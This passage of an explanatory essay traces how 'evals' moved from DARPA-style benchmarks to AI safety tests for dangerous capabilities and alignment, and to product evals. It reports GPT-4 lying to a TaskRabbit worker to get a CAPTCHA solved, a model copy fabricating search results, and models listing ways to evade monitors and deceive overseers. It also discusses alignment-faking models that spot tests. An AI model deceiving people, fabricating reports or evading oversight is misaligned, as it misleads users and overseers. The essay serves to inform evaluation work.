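# What "evals" means in AI safety: the history and senses of the word

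## What did "eval" mean before AI safety took it up?

"Eval" is short for "evaluation", which in artificial intelligence means a test of a system. Different groups now use the short form for different tests. Machine-learning researchers mean the standard tests they use to compare models. Companies that build products on language models mean checks that a product does its job, and OpenAI has published test-running software called Evals. People in AI safety usually mean tests of whether a model could cause serious harm, or would choose to. The research sense is the oldest, and the other groups took much of their vocabulary from it.

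### Evaluations, benchmarks and harnesses

An evaluation can be as informal as typing twenty questions into a chatbot and marking the answers. A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of tasks with a common scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset and a metric as a benchmark once a community of researchers has adopted them as its framework for comparing methods. Even a well-made test would not qualify if only its author ran it.

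A small example is MNIST, a benchmark from the 1990s that Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use to explain the idea. The system receives a small grey image of a handwritten digit and has to output the right number from 0 to 9. The test set contains 10,000 such images, each with its correct label. A system that gets 13 of them wrong scores 99.87%, which is about where current methods stand, so researchers regard MNIST as solved. In symbols, the error on the test set is

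R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the system, xᵢ an image, yᵢ its correct label, n the number of images, and ℓ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

The score on those 10,000 digits is useful because it estimates how the system would do on new digits. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this estimate is justified if the test examples are independent of the system, are drawn independently from the same population as the new digits, and are numerous enough. The first condition rules out training on the test examples.

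An evaluation harness is software that feeds test tasks to a model, collects its answers and scores them. A few lines of code are enough for MNIST. A harness for language models needs more code, because a correct answer can take many forms and small changes in the wording of a question can change the score.

### The common task method

Raji and colleagues recount that computer buyers were already running benchmark programs on rival machines in the 1960s to decide which one to purchase. Speech and language researchers adopted the practice late. Kenneth Church, a computational linguist, recalls that evaluation was "not a thing" when he was a graduate student in the late 1970s. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes a cycle in which researchers declared every problem in their last grant proposal solved and then asked for money to attack something harder. When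 Church began work on labelling the parts of speech in a sentence, colleagues wrongly told him that the problem was already solved.

John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote in 1969 that speech recognition attracted money through "deceit" and "glamour", and American funding for the field largely stopped from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. An impressive demonstration could do little to persuade a critic like Pierce, since the people who built the system also chose the speaker, the sentences and the timing.

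DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, restarted the work using what is now called the common task method or common task framework. The sponsor first picks a narrow task and defines a correct answer. It then collects data, publishes one part for every team to build with, and withholds the rest. When the teams are ready, they receive the withheld inputs, run their systems on them and report the outputs. A neutral referee scores every team by the same rule, so the sponsor never has to take a team's word for how well its system works. The teams then meet to compare results. According to the abstract of a talk at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, AAAS (2011), DARPA has organized most of its speech and language research this way since 1987, and the practice began as a guard against fraud.

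It is less clear who deserves the credit. Church and Hestness credit Charles Wayne, a program manager who, in their account, revived funding in the mid-1980s by insisting on evaluation. But AI Magazine (2020) dates Wayne's first spell as a DARPA program manager to 1988–1992, after the first tests took place. Wayne had a long career in defense and intelligence and may have been influential from another post. Raji and colleagues also name Fred Jelinek of IBM as a driving force.

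### The speech tests of March 1987

Much of the method was still missing in the first round. The task was to transcribe spoken queries of the kind a naval officer might put to a database of ships and ports. BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, had generated about 2,800 sentences from some 950 patterns, with a vocabulary of roughly 1,000 words, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them aloud. About half of the recordings were for training and the rest for testing. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, the government laboratory that is now NIST, organized the round. His *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987) reports that the test recordings went to BBN and Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in the last week of February, shortly before the meeting.

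The original plan provided 1,200 test sentences for each type of system. In January the participants cut this to 100, partly because the systems were slow. Systems that had to adapt to a known voice were tested on four speakers reading 25 sentences each, and systems meant to work with any voice were tested on ten speakers reading ten each. Each laboratory had to process all 100 sentences, including any its system failed to parse. It also had to run the test twice, once with a grammar restricting which words could follow which and once without, changing nothing else.

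A sentence counted as correct only if every word was right and the system had added or dropped none. The score for individual words depended on whether insertions were counted. Suppose the speaker said "show ships in Bering Strait" and the system produced "show the ship in Bering Strait". Four of the five spoken words are right, which gives 80%. But the system also replaced one word and inserted another, and two errors against five spoken words is an error rate of 40%. The March rules required laboratories to report the percentage of words correct but made the word-level count of insertions optional, so a laboratory could have reported the 80% and left out the 40%.

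Pallett's procedures also called for "live talkers", visitors who read 30 sentences each into a microphone at the laboratory. Two of the three were supposed to wait for the system to recognize each sentence before reading the next, but the systems got through only three to five sentences in half an hour. In *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, Pallett (1988) reported that error rates for the live talkers were similar to those for the recorded speakers but higher than those for some of the practised speakers whom laboratories used in their demonstrations. This directly confirmed the funders' suspicion. The organizers dropped the live sessions in 1988 because they took a great deal of work, and from then on used only the recorded test set.

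The March round was nearly worthless as a contest between BBN and CMU. BBN reported results on the four-speaker set, and CMU reported about a month later on the ten-speaker set. They also used different scoring programs, because nobody had yet agreed on a standard one. CMU's system could output "CITRUS-1" to mark one pronunciation of "citrus", and BBN's wrote San Diego as two words where the official lexicon had one. A naive program would have marked both as mistakes. The sample of 100 sentences was also small. For a system that got half of them right, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points in either direction, and probably more with so few speakers.

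The test material was also not entirely new to the two laboratories, which had the full list of sentences from which the organizers drew it. Pallett concedes that in some cases the grammars had been fitted to that list. The choice of grammar greatly affected the scores. In figures he treats as representative of the next round, in October 1987, the best results were about 96% of words correct, while the worst result without a grammar was about 20%.

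The organizers fixed much of this within fifteen months. The Bureau took scoring programs from BBN, CMU, Texas Instruments and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, combined their best features into one program, and distributed it for the October meeting. In June 1988 every system was tested on the same 300 sentences. By then the sponsor had one test and one scoring rule for everybody, which was most of what the method was meant to provide.

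Researchers disliked regular testing at first. Church and Hestness report the complaint that it was like being back in first grade. In the account they take from the linguist Mark Liberman, researchers were won over because a team with the training data and the scoring rule could also test itself. People who had objected to two official tests a year began to run their own every hour, keeping whatever change raised the score. Some groups joined the official evaluations without any funding. The practice then spread to document search, machine translation and face recognition. Evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later. Church and Hestness think the field is much better off for this, though they worry about "mindless metrics", a complaint that critics of benchmarks still make.

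### The short form

Evaluations were now regular events that needed names, and "eval" made a convenient ending. PARSEVAL is a metric for parsing, the analysis of sentence structure. Senseval, first held in the summer of 1998, was an open exercise for programs that decide which meaning of an ambiguous word a writer intended, such as whether "bank" means the side of a river or a place that lends money. It had tasks in English, French and Italian, and 23 research groups entered systems. *Proceedings of the Pilot SENSEVAL* (Kilgarriff and Palmer, 1998) collects the papers from the workshop held that September at Herstmonceux Castle in Sussex. Two more rounds followed, in 2001 and 2004. For the fourth, in 2007, the organizers added tasks beyond word meanings and changed the name to SemEval, for "semantic evaluation" (ACL, *SemEval Portal*).

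The noun "eval" on its own is harder to date. The earliest dated example found so far is in *Broadcast News* (Ellis, 1998), a set of slides from September 1998 by Dan Ellis of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. Ellis uses "1996 eval" for a round of tests on transcribing news broadcasts. The word is surely older in speech. The disc on which the 1987 recordings later appeared has directories called "ind_eval" and "dep_eval", but the disc's editors added the references to them when they revised Pallett's text, so they aren't evidence of usage in 1987 or 1988. Directory names are also weak evidence of how people talked. The slides don't show when staff at AI laboratories began to say "evals".

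By 2021 the laboratories were using "Eval" as an ending in names. That July OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, to measure Codex, a model it had trained to write code. Each problem describes a function in words, the model writes the function, and a program runs it against tests that a correct solution must pass. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, while the general-purpose model GPT-3 solved none. The name can mislead, because no human takes the test or marks it. OpenAI's staff wrote the problems by hand because solutions to existing exercises were likely to be in the model's training data, much the same worry as with BBN's sentences.

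The earlier difficulty with scoring programs had also returned. EleutherAI, a group that builds openly available language models, often could not reproduce the scores in other people's papers. A published prompt might differ from the one the researchers had used, or two teams might have formatted the same question differently. EleutherAI built the Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, to address this. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that each task in the library includes the data, the wording of the prompt, the form of answer to request from the model, and the rule for turning outputs into a score. Anyone can then run the same task on another model without rebuilding it. The paper dates the software to 2021, but the code repository for EleutherAI's *lm-eval* (2020) goes back to 28 August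 2020. The repository's address uses the full word, "lm-evaluation-harness", so the 2020 date may not apply to the short name.

"Eval" also has unrelated uses. In many programming languages, the eval() function runs text as code, and chess players call an engine's score for a position its "eval". Students fill in "evals" of their courses, and office workers do the same for colleagues.

Among AI researchers in 2021, an eval was a test that gave systems a numerical score so they could be ranked. Raji and colleagues note that the model with the best score on a benchmark counts as the "state of the art" for its task. A higher score was better, unless it counted errors, and a good result was good news for the model's developers. This was the word's usual meaning when Beth Barnes, in a post that year, called for research on evaluating whether models are aligned.

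## How did "evals" come to mean tests for catastrophic danger?

Barnes, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, published a very short post called *A very crude deception eval is already passed* on 29 October 2021. The date comes from *AI Evaluations*, a collection of posts on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people in AI safety write. Barnes used "evals" in the first sentence without explaining it, so she evidently expected readers to know the word. Her test addressed the less familiar question of when models were becoming capable of deceiving people.

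Barnes asked a language model how an AI under human supervision could pursue goals of its own. Its answers included getting into the systems that monitored the AI, convincing the humans that the AI's goals matched theirs and, when Barnes pressed for more, playing on the humans' fears. Barnes thought this was a weak test, because it gave almost no evidence about whether a model was actually trying to deceive anyone, and the model might only have been imitating text from its training. She had no test set or scoring rule, and she had restarted once or twice when the model began repeating itself. But a pass on her eval was a warning, which changed the usual way of reading a result.

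### The evaluations project at ARC

In 2022 Barnes started an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley under the researcher Paul Christiano. An early record of the project is a request for paid helpers from 19 July, *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* (Barnes, 2022), which compared the work to a text-based game. A model tried to gain money and copy itself, and the helpers decided how the world responded to each move. They also debated where models would get stuck. One person would name a step that a power-seeking model would need and that current models seemed unable to do with any prompt. Others would then look for a way around the step or try to get a model to do it.

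That request doesn't use the word "evals", though by May 2023 other researchers were calling the team ARC Evals. The team already had a use in mind for its results. For example, an AI company might promise that once its models reached a certain level of capability, it would not train a larger one until it met a certain standard of alignment, which roughly means that a model does what its developers intend.

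Anthropic used a cheaper method in December 2022. Its researchers had language models write large sets of test questions, some of them about safety, such as whether the model would object to being shut down. The questions were multiple-choice, so a program could mark them. This was an ordinary benchmark on a new subject. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) considered automatic question-writing a promising way to cover many situations, but pointed out that a model may say it doesn't mind being shut down and still behave differently when it has a real chance to prevent it.

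### Barnes's talk

Early in 2023 Barnes gave a talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI. Part of her aim was to explain what people meant by "this evals thing", so she sorted the work by effort and by purpose. Some tests run automatically and produce a number quickly with little effort, while others take many researchers months of probing. Some researchers were studying early signs of dangerous abilities that they expected in future models, while others wanted to judge whether a particular model, existing or soon to exist, could itself cause an existential catastrophe. Barnes thought that most groups were running quick, automatic tests for early signs, whereas ARC had chosen the labor-intensive work of judging whether particular models could cause such a catastrophe.

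Its threshold was whether anyone could get a model to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory, including by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of the task). Barnes gave two reasons for starting there. In many of the disasters her team had thought through, the model at some stage spreads across the internet and becomes hard to switch off. This stage would also probably come before some of the more exotic ones, since a model that can't make a small change to its own program without breaking it is unlikely to redesign itself into something far more intelligent. She conceded that the threshold missed other dangers. Somebody might use a model with narrow scientific skills to build a biological weapon, and a chatbot with millions of users might push them all in one direction even if it couldn't run a server.

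To test a model, the team wrapped it in a small program that gave it a goal, let it run commands on a server and let it delegate parts of the job to copies of itself. In an example Barnes showed, text-davinci-003, then one of the most capable public models, had to improve this program so that it would show the model how much more text it could take in. The model sensibly gave a copy of itself the job of finding the relevant code. The copy searched the file and found nothing, but it reported matches and gave the first copy an invented summary of them to work from. On other occasions the model deleted the files it was running on. Barnes allowed that fine-tuning might stop the model inventing results, but it had too many other problems, including a poor grasp of which program was running where. Still, it had broken the job into reasonable parts. She said that a few years earlier it would hardly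 have made sense to ask whether a text predictor could copy itself.

Barnes named two weaknesses in the method, cost and subjectivity, both because it relied on people. When the model tried something illegal or slow, a person had to stop it and make up a plausible response. A person also often had to judge whether the model had succeeded. The researchers corrected some of the model's mistakes by hand to see whether it then finished the task or ran into new trouble. This gave them an idea of how far it was from succeeding.

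She wasn't very worried about the cost, because a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that might destroy the world could reasonably spend a few percent of that on checking it. Subjectivity worried her more, because she hoped that companies would bind themselves to the results, and an auditor who disliked a company could be biased against it. She proposed writing down what the human should do in as much detail as possible, though she expected some discretion to remain. ARC was therefore giving up the neutral scoring that DARPA's common task method had provided.

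The talk also explains why the first safety evals tested ability and largely left alignment alone. When ARC asked text-davinci-003 to do alarming things, the model tried and failed rather than refusing, so the only reason to think it safe was that it lacked the ability. Barnes expected alignment evaluations to matter once models could do the damage and the case for safety depended on their refusing to do it.

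### GPT-4

By March 2023 ARC had tested two much stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, before their wider release. ARC's project, later named METR, announced this on 17 March in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the document on risks that accompanied the model, describes the GPT-4 tests more fully. ARC put GPT-4 in a loop much like the one in Barnes's talk, with a little money and an account through which it could call a language model. ARC then tested whether it could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. ARC also tested separate parts of the job, such as planning, installing another language model on a server and hiring people for small tasks. It found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating on its own.

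The best-known episode came from one of the smaller tasks, in which GPT-4 had to get someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. The episode is evidence that GPT-4 would lie when a lie was useful, but it is poor evidence that the model could survive by itself on the internet, which is what ARC was testing and what the model failed to do.

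That failure supported only a preliminary conclusion, because ARC had tested several early versions without being able to fine-tune them, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. OpenAI itself wrote that a reliable judgement would require tests of the final model and fine-tuning by ARC. The danger was that users would soon find some trick that ARC had missed. In a July 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Barnes said that her team had forecast how quickly this would happen, and that the public's discoveries were at the low end of what they had expected. ARC's conclusion seems to have been about right, though nobody could have known that in March 2023.

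Tests for replication then became routine at the large laboratories. METR claims credit for this in its recruitment material, and some evidence supports the claim. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports such a test on a later model, which succeeded in none of 100 trials but completed some of the steps. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing agents that work through a computer's command line, cites later tests by other researchers that found 11 of 32 systems able to replicate. To meet ARC's threshold, however, a model would have to not only copy itself but also pay for its computers and keep anyone from turning them off.

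### Capability and alignment

Shevlane and colleagues published their paper in May 2023. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. Until then, most evaluations for harm had measured things like racial bias, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text. Shevlane and colleagues proposed extending this work to "extreme" risks, which they suggested meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

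The paper divided the new tests into two kinds. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can cause such harm, and the abilities to look for include hacking, deception, manipulation, acquiring weapons and long-term planning. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model has a propensity to use its abilities that way. The phrase "dangerous capabilities evaluations" was already in use, since OpenAI's Jade Leung and two others had organized a workshop on them in February. ARC, too, had planned from the start to build capability evaluations first and alignment evaluations later. The paper defined both terms, and people at competing companies signed it.

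The division follows from a simple account of the risk, in which a model can cause a disaster only if it has dangerous abilities and either a person misuses them or the model's own goals lead it to cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues therefore advised developers to assume the worst about misuse and misalignment and ask whether the model's abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm. If they would not be, the model's goals hardly matter. Otherwise, the developer needs strong protection against misuse and strong evidence from alignment evaluations before releasing it.

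Evidence that a model will behave well is harder to get than evidence of what it can do. A single success proves that a model can do something, but no number of good answers proves that it will behave well everywhere. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be the most difficult part for this reason, and they noted that a model aware of being tested could fake good behaviour. A commenter on LessWrong objected more basically that the plan was to build something dangerous and then check how much damage it had done. The paper does recommend testing smaller models first and continuing the tests during training, but it also concedes that some abilities appear only at larger scale, so these precautions only partly answer the objection.

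The two categories remained in use. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) uses them to define safety evaluations, and *ANCHOR* calls dangerous-capability evaluations "central" to understanding catastrophic risk. The short form "evals" took longer to become standard. Shevlane and colleagues generally wrote "evaluations" in full, while people discussing their paper on forums wrote "model evals", which one reader found jargony and likely to exclude outsiders.

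According to METR's *Updates*, ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it became METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. The new name dropped the word "Evals" just as others were starting to use it. When Filan asked Barnes what made something an eval, she said that the word wasn't that important and described her team's procedure instead. The team starts with a story of how something terrible might happen, works out what the model would have to do in it, and turns those activities into tasks that a model can attempt safely and repeatedly.

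### Two forum definitions

LessWrong users can label posts with the tag *AI Evaluations*, which has a page with a short description at the top. That description is limited evidence of what the community meant by the word. According to a note on the page, GPT-4 wrote the first draft from three posts: Barnes's of October 2021, one about ARC's tests of GPT-4, and one by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A person reviewed the draft, and the last edit was on 1 August 2023. The definition therefore mostly reflects somebody's choice of three posts, and its examples of what a test might look for (replicating, acquiring resources, avoiding shutdown) are ARC's threshold.

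The description takes its main distinction, between behavioural and understanding-based evaluations, from Hubinger's post of 15 March 2023. Hubinger accepted behavioural tests like ARC's as a way to measure capabilities, because a model will have trouble hiding an ability under fine-tuning that corrects every poor performance. Fine-tuning doesn't correct a model that only pretends to be aligned, since the model already appears to be doing well. Anyone testing for deception may therefore be up against a highly capable model, and Hubinger suspected that catching such a model could be harder than avoiding training one. Worse, if passing a behavioural test came to count as proof of safety, companies would have little reason to investigate further.

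Hubinger also proposed examining the developers, who would have to show that they understood what kind of model they had produced and why. The requirement would be stricter for more capable models. Hubinger admitted that nobody knew how developers could show such understanding. One existing technique, causal scrubbing, tests a proposed explanation of how a model's inner parts produce its behaviour. But it would accept the explanation that every part matters for everything, an uninformative claim that could safely be made about any model.

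Later writers still worried about deceptive models but mostly stopped using "understanding-based" as a category of evaluation. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluations to eventually inspect how a model produces its behaviour, whereas Hubinger wanted to test how well its developers understand it. Few posts under the LessWrong tag use "understanding-based" in their titles. Several from 2026 are about eval awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which is one of the things that would make Hubinger's deceptive model possible. The tag's description has not changed since August 2023, although the posts listed below it run to May 2026. The *AI Evaluations* tag on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, has the same description.

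The posts that people file under the tag are better evidence of how they use the word. They include ARC's reports and studies of scheming models, but also a comparison of compressed versions of the Llama model, ideas for measuring creativity and one person's chess test for models. In 2025 the Alignment Forum recorded that a case study on whether AI could plan the manufacture of a physical part had been added. On LessWrong, then, the catastrophic sense did not replace the older one. *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, a post from September 2025, uses the word as a verb, and that December another contributor posted an argument about what an evaluation is.

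*AI evaluations and standards*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, defines evals as "processes that check or audit AI models" and extends the work to writing and enforcing standards. The entry, last edited on 25 April 2023, groups posts on the EU's AI law and international banking rules with posts about tests. Including standards and enforcement is close to what Barnes wanted evals for, since a threshold matters little unless somebody has agreed to act on it, but it also stretches the word to cover rules and their enforcement as well as tests. The entry also uses "safety evaluations" as another name for alignment evaluations, whereas most later writers use the term to include tests of dangerous capabilities.

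### Safety evals in 2026

In the 2024 interview, Barnes said the most realistic test she could imagine was a task lasting several weeks, on which a model might use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Evaluations have since moved in that direction, from questions and short exchanges towards long runs by agents that can use real tools. *ANCHOR*, for instance, tests whether agents able to run their own code will help a malicious user produce something harmful. Under the 2023 definitions, this is largely an alignment evaluation, because Shevlane and colleagues classed resistance to malicious users as part of alignment.

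METR still tests models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It now also examines the protections around them. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and in October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. METR also reviews companies' written arguments about risk, which makes its work more like auditing as the EA Forum defines it.

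Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that realistic tests can do harm when they involve contact with the outside world. Their example was the deceptive messages that GPT-4 wrote to the TaskRabbit worker. In the extreme case, they thought, a badly managed test of whether a model can spread by itself could result in the model spreading.

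## How do product evals, benchmarks and safety evals differ?

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4, published its findings on the model's dangers, and released free software called Evals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described Evals as a "framework for automated evaluation of AI model performance" in a post reproduced in TechBriefly's *You can improve GPT-4 with OpenAI Evals* (2023).

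The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-4*, describes both kinds of test in different words. In the section on risks, OpenAI reports that more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk had attacked the model, and that it was working with outside researchers to build "evaluations for dangerous capabilities". The short form, "evals", appears only in connection with the Evals software, which OpenAI presented as a way to create and run benchmarks. The company used it to find its models' weaknesses and to check that new versions had not lost abilities the old ones had. It published ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong as an example for outside contributors. OpenAI also reported that Stripe, a payments company, had used Evals to help measure the accuracy of a documentation tool built on GPT. Stripe was testing a product rather than ranking models, so the software already had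 this second use when it came out.

An early version of OpenAI's *Evals*, the introductory page that accompanies the code, described the software as a framework for "evaluating OpenAI models". A later version extended this to any system containing a language model, including agents that use tools, and defined an eval as a task for judging the quality of a system's behavior. Both versions offered access to GPT-4 in return for good public tests. On the software's download page, OpenAI also invites companies to build private evals from their own data. These private tests are not benchmarks, since nobody outside the company uses them.

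By November 2025 OpenAI was recommending evals to managers. *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) compares them to product requirement documents, since both turn vague goals into specific ones. OpenAI had also built an online service for running evals, separate from the free software. In June 2026 it announced that this service would close on 30 November and directed users to another tool, Promptfoo.

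### Product evals

In hamel.dev's *AI Evals* (2026), Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach courses on testing AI products, define product evals as measures of whether an AI product does what its makers want. The product includes everything around the model, such as its instructions, the documents it can look up and the tools it can use. Their example is an assistant that cancels customers' orders. One eval might check that it chose the right order, and another that it waited for the cancellation to go through before confirming it to the customer. A model's score on graduate-level science questions reveals little about either, because the benchmark doesn't involve the shop's systems. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* similarly says that a model that leads public rankings may still fail when used with a company's own data and safeguards and in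 longer conversations.

Husain and Shankar advise teams to start by having somebody who knows the customers read about 100 conversation records, at least the first 30 without suggestions from an AI, and note what went wrong. The team then groups the notes into types of failure, counts them, and builds automatic tests for the types that are worth the effort. A few lines of code can check whether the assistant cancelled the order the customer specified. Judging its tone takes a person or a second language model, which the team has to check against 100 to 200 expert-labelled examples. On their own projects, Husain and Shankar spent 60–80% of development time on this kind of work.

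A product team's standards often change as it reads its assistant's conversations. A shop may want its assistant to pass refund requests to a human, and learn only from the conversations that customers find this frustrating. It then has to revise the test, whereas a benchmark has to stay fixed for its scores to remain comparable. Husain and Shankar also say that a team that passes all its evals has probably made them too easy, and that a pass rate of 70% might be more informative.

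In early September 2025, developers argued on Twitter about whether product teams needed evals. The Ben's Bites newsletter issue *Any model in your CLI* summarizes both sides. Under the title "Evals are a scam", a critic identified only as Alex objected to letting outsiders who know nothing about a product decide what to measure, and complained that most evals companies really sell record-keeping software and complexity. Shankar replied that an expert who regularly uses the product and adjusts it by feel is already doing evals. On this view, most teams that say they don't do evals are in fact doing them.

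Both wanted people who know the product to be in charge, so they disagreed less than the slogans suggest. But Shankar's defence makes the word "evals" very broad. If adjusting by feel counts, nearly every team that looks at its own product does evals, and the word no longer separates careful testing from casual use. Some participants also had a commercial interest. Ankur Goyal, who argued that A/B testing (giving two versions to different customers and comparing the results) couldn't keep up with AI, runs a company that sells evals software. Ben Hylak, who questioned who needs evals, is an executive at a company that sells A/B testing.

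### Two definitions that leave each other out

On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar write that people who say "evals" usually mean either model benchmarks or product evals, a definition that leaves out tests for catastrophic danger. By contrast, *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) uses "evaluation" for all measurement of how AI systems behave and affect society, but reserves "Evals" for work on whether a system is safe, so an ordinary benchmark counts as an evaluation but not an eval.

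Burden and colleagues collected more than 125 papers and sorted them into six paradigms by goals, methods and research culture. They put 72 papers under benchmarking and 13 under Evals. Another 18 test hypotheses about how models reason, and 15 use methods from psychology to measure underlying abilities. Ten apply the kind of verification that engineers use for self-driving cars, and only four study what happens when people use AI for real tasks. A few papers count more than once, such as Anthropic's December 2022 paper on model-written questions, which counts under both benchmarking and Evals.

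These counts don't measure how often people use the word, because Burden and colleagues picked the papers by hand, looking for variety and favouring the past five years. They also classified each paper by what its authors did, whatever they called it. Companies have little reason to write up their product evals as research papers, so a survey of papers would miss most of them.

Each definition suits its readers, because product teams and safety researchers seldom need each other's results. A team building a shopping assistant might test how it handles refunds, for example, while a safety researcher might test whether a model can copy itself to another server. The two groups can get confused when they talk to each other. Burden and colleagues point out that both use the term "capability evaluations", which regulators and AI developers use to decide whether a system is safe to release and customers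 use to decide whether it can take over a task.

### One assistant, four tests

Suppose a shop builds the order-cancellation assistant on a general-purpose model from a large AI company. People could run at least four kinds of test on the assistant or its underlying model.

| Sense | Question | Who asks | Effort to draw out ability | What a high score means | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How well does the model answer a shared set of science questions? | Researchers and model developers | Usually a standard set-up for every model | The model is strong compared with others | Which model to build on |
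| Product eval | Does the assistant cancel the right order and report the result correctly? | The shop's own team | None beyond normal use | The assistant works on the cases tested | Release the new version or fix it |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Could the model break into the shop's servers if somebody wanted it to? | The model's developer, outside testers, governments | As much as possible, including special tools and extra training | The model can cause harm | Add protections, or limit or delay release |
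| Alignment evaluation | Would the model hide a failed cancellation to appear successful? | The same groups | Little; the tester sets up realistic temptations | If the score counts bad behaviour, the model tends to misbehave | Retrain it, monitor it or withhold it |

The effort differs because the testers want to estimate different things. The shop wants to know what its customers will get, so it tests the assistant as they will use it. Testers looking for dangerous capabilities want to know the most the model could do, so they rewrite prompts, add tools and fine-tune the model, which evaluators call elicitation. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes the aim as finding an upper bound on what models can do, whereas alignment evaluations examine what they do by default. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that benchmarks often fail to give such a bound. They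 also may not predict how a model behaves in use.

Product evals and alignment evaluations can also examine the same mistake. If a shop's assistant tells a customer that it has cancelled an order when it hasn't, the shop records a failure and may change the assistant's instructions. An alignment evaluator would check whether the model saw the error message from the failed cancellation. A model that missed the message is unreliable, but one that saw it and lied might also lie in a more serious situation.

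The same number can also be bad news for opposite reasons. Imagine a model that succeeds in 3 of 100 attempts at a task. If the task is cancelling an order, the product is useless. If it is breaking into a server, 3% may be alarming, because an attacker can keep trying. With a 3% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

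or about 78%. This assumes that failed attempts don't alert the defenders, and that the attacker can tell when one has worked. It also treats 3% as the true rate, which 100 attempts can't establish. By a standard calculation (a 95% confidence interval), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, which would make the chance of a success in 50 attempts anywhere from about 27% to 99%.

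Whether such a result matters in practice depends on what the attacker could do without the model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, therefore separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of its effect on people. Uplift studies are of the second kind and compare how well people do a task with and without the model. CSET cites one on planning biological attacks, in which participants' expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model. A high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation may therefore not show how much danger the model adds.

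### Red-teaming and audits

People often use "red-teaming" and "evals" for the same work. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or behave badly, usually by probing it and adapting to its answers. A red-teamer might spend an afternoon persuading the shop's assistant to cancel a stranger's order. One success would show that this can happen, but almost nothing about how often it would happen with ordinary customers. To estimate that, the team could test the assistant on 200 realistic conversations and count the failures. It could also turn the red-teamer's trick into a test and run it after every change.

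Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, draws roughly this line between red-teaming and benchmarking in *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024), but counts both as evals. The guide adds that benchmark designers should interact with the model as little as possible, to avoid fitting the questions to one model's peculiarities, whereas red-teamers do the opposite. Burden and colleagues likewise treat red-teaming as a common method within their Evals paradigm. Red-teaming and evals overlap, but the words aren't interchangeable, because many evals involve no attempt to break anything. CSET warns that "red-teaming" has also acquired several meanings.

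In an audit, an outside party checks whether a developer or model meets a stated standard. If the shop promised never to cancel an order without the customer's confirmation, an auditor could run evals to see whether the assistant complies, but would probably also read the shop's records and ask what it did after earlier failures. An eval that lacks either a standard or an outside examiner isn't an audit. This distinction needed some defending in AI safety, where the same organizations do both kinds of work. In May 2024, for example, Barnes published a LessWrong post called *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*.

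The EU's AI Act also uses "evaluation" in two ways, as Burden and colleagues note. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model falls under stricter rules if an evaluation with suitable technical tools shows that it has "high impact capabilities". Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must then "perform model evaluation" to identify and reduce systemic risks. Good benchmarks might settle whether a model is capable enough for the stricter rules to apply, but they would be a poor way to meet the Article 55 duty, which calls for a search for specific dangers.

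### When a safety eval finds nothing

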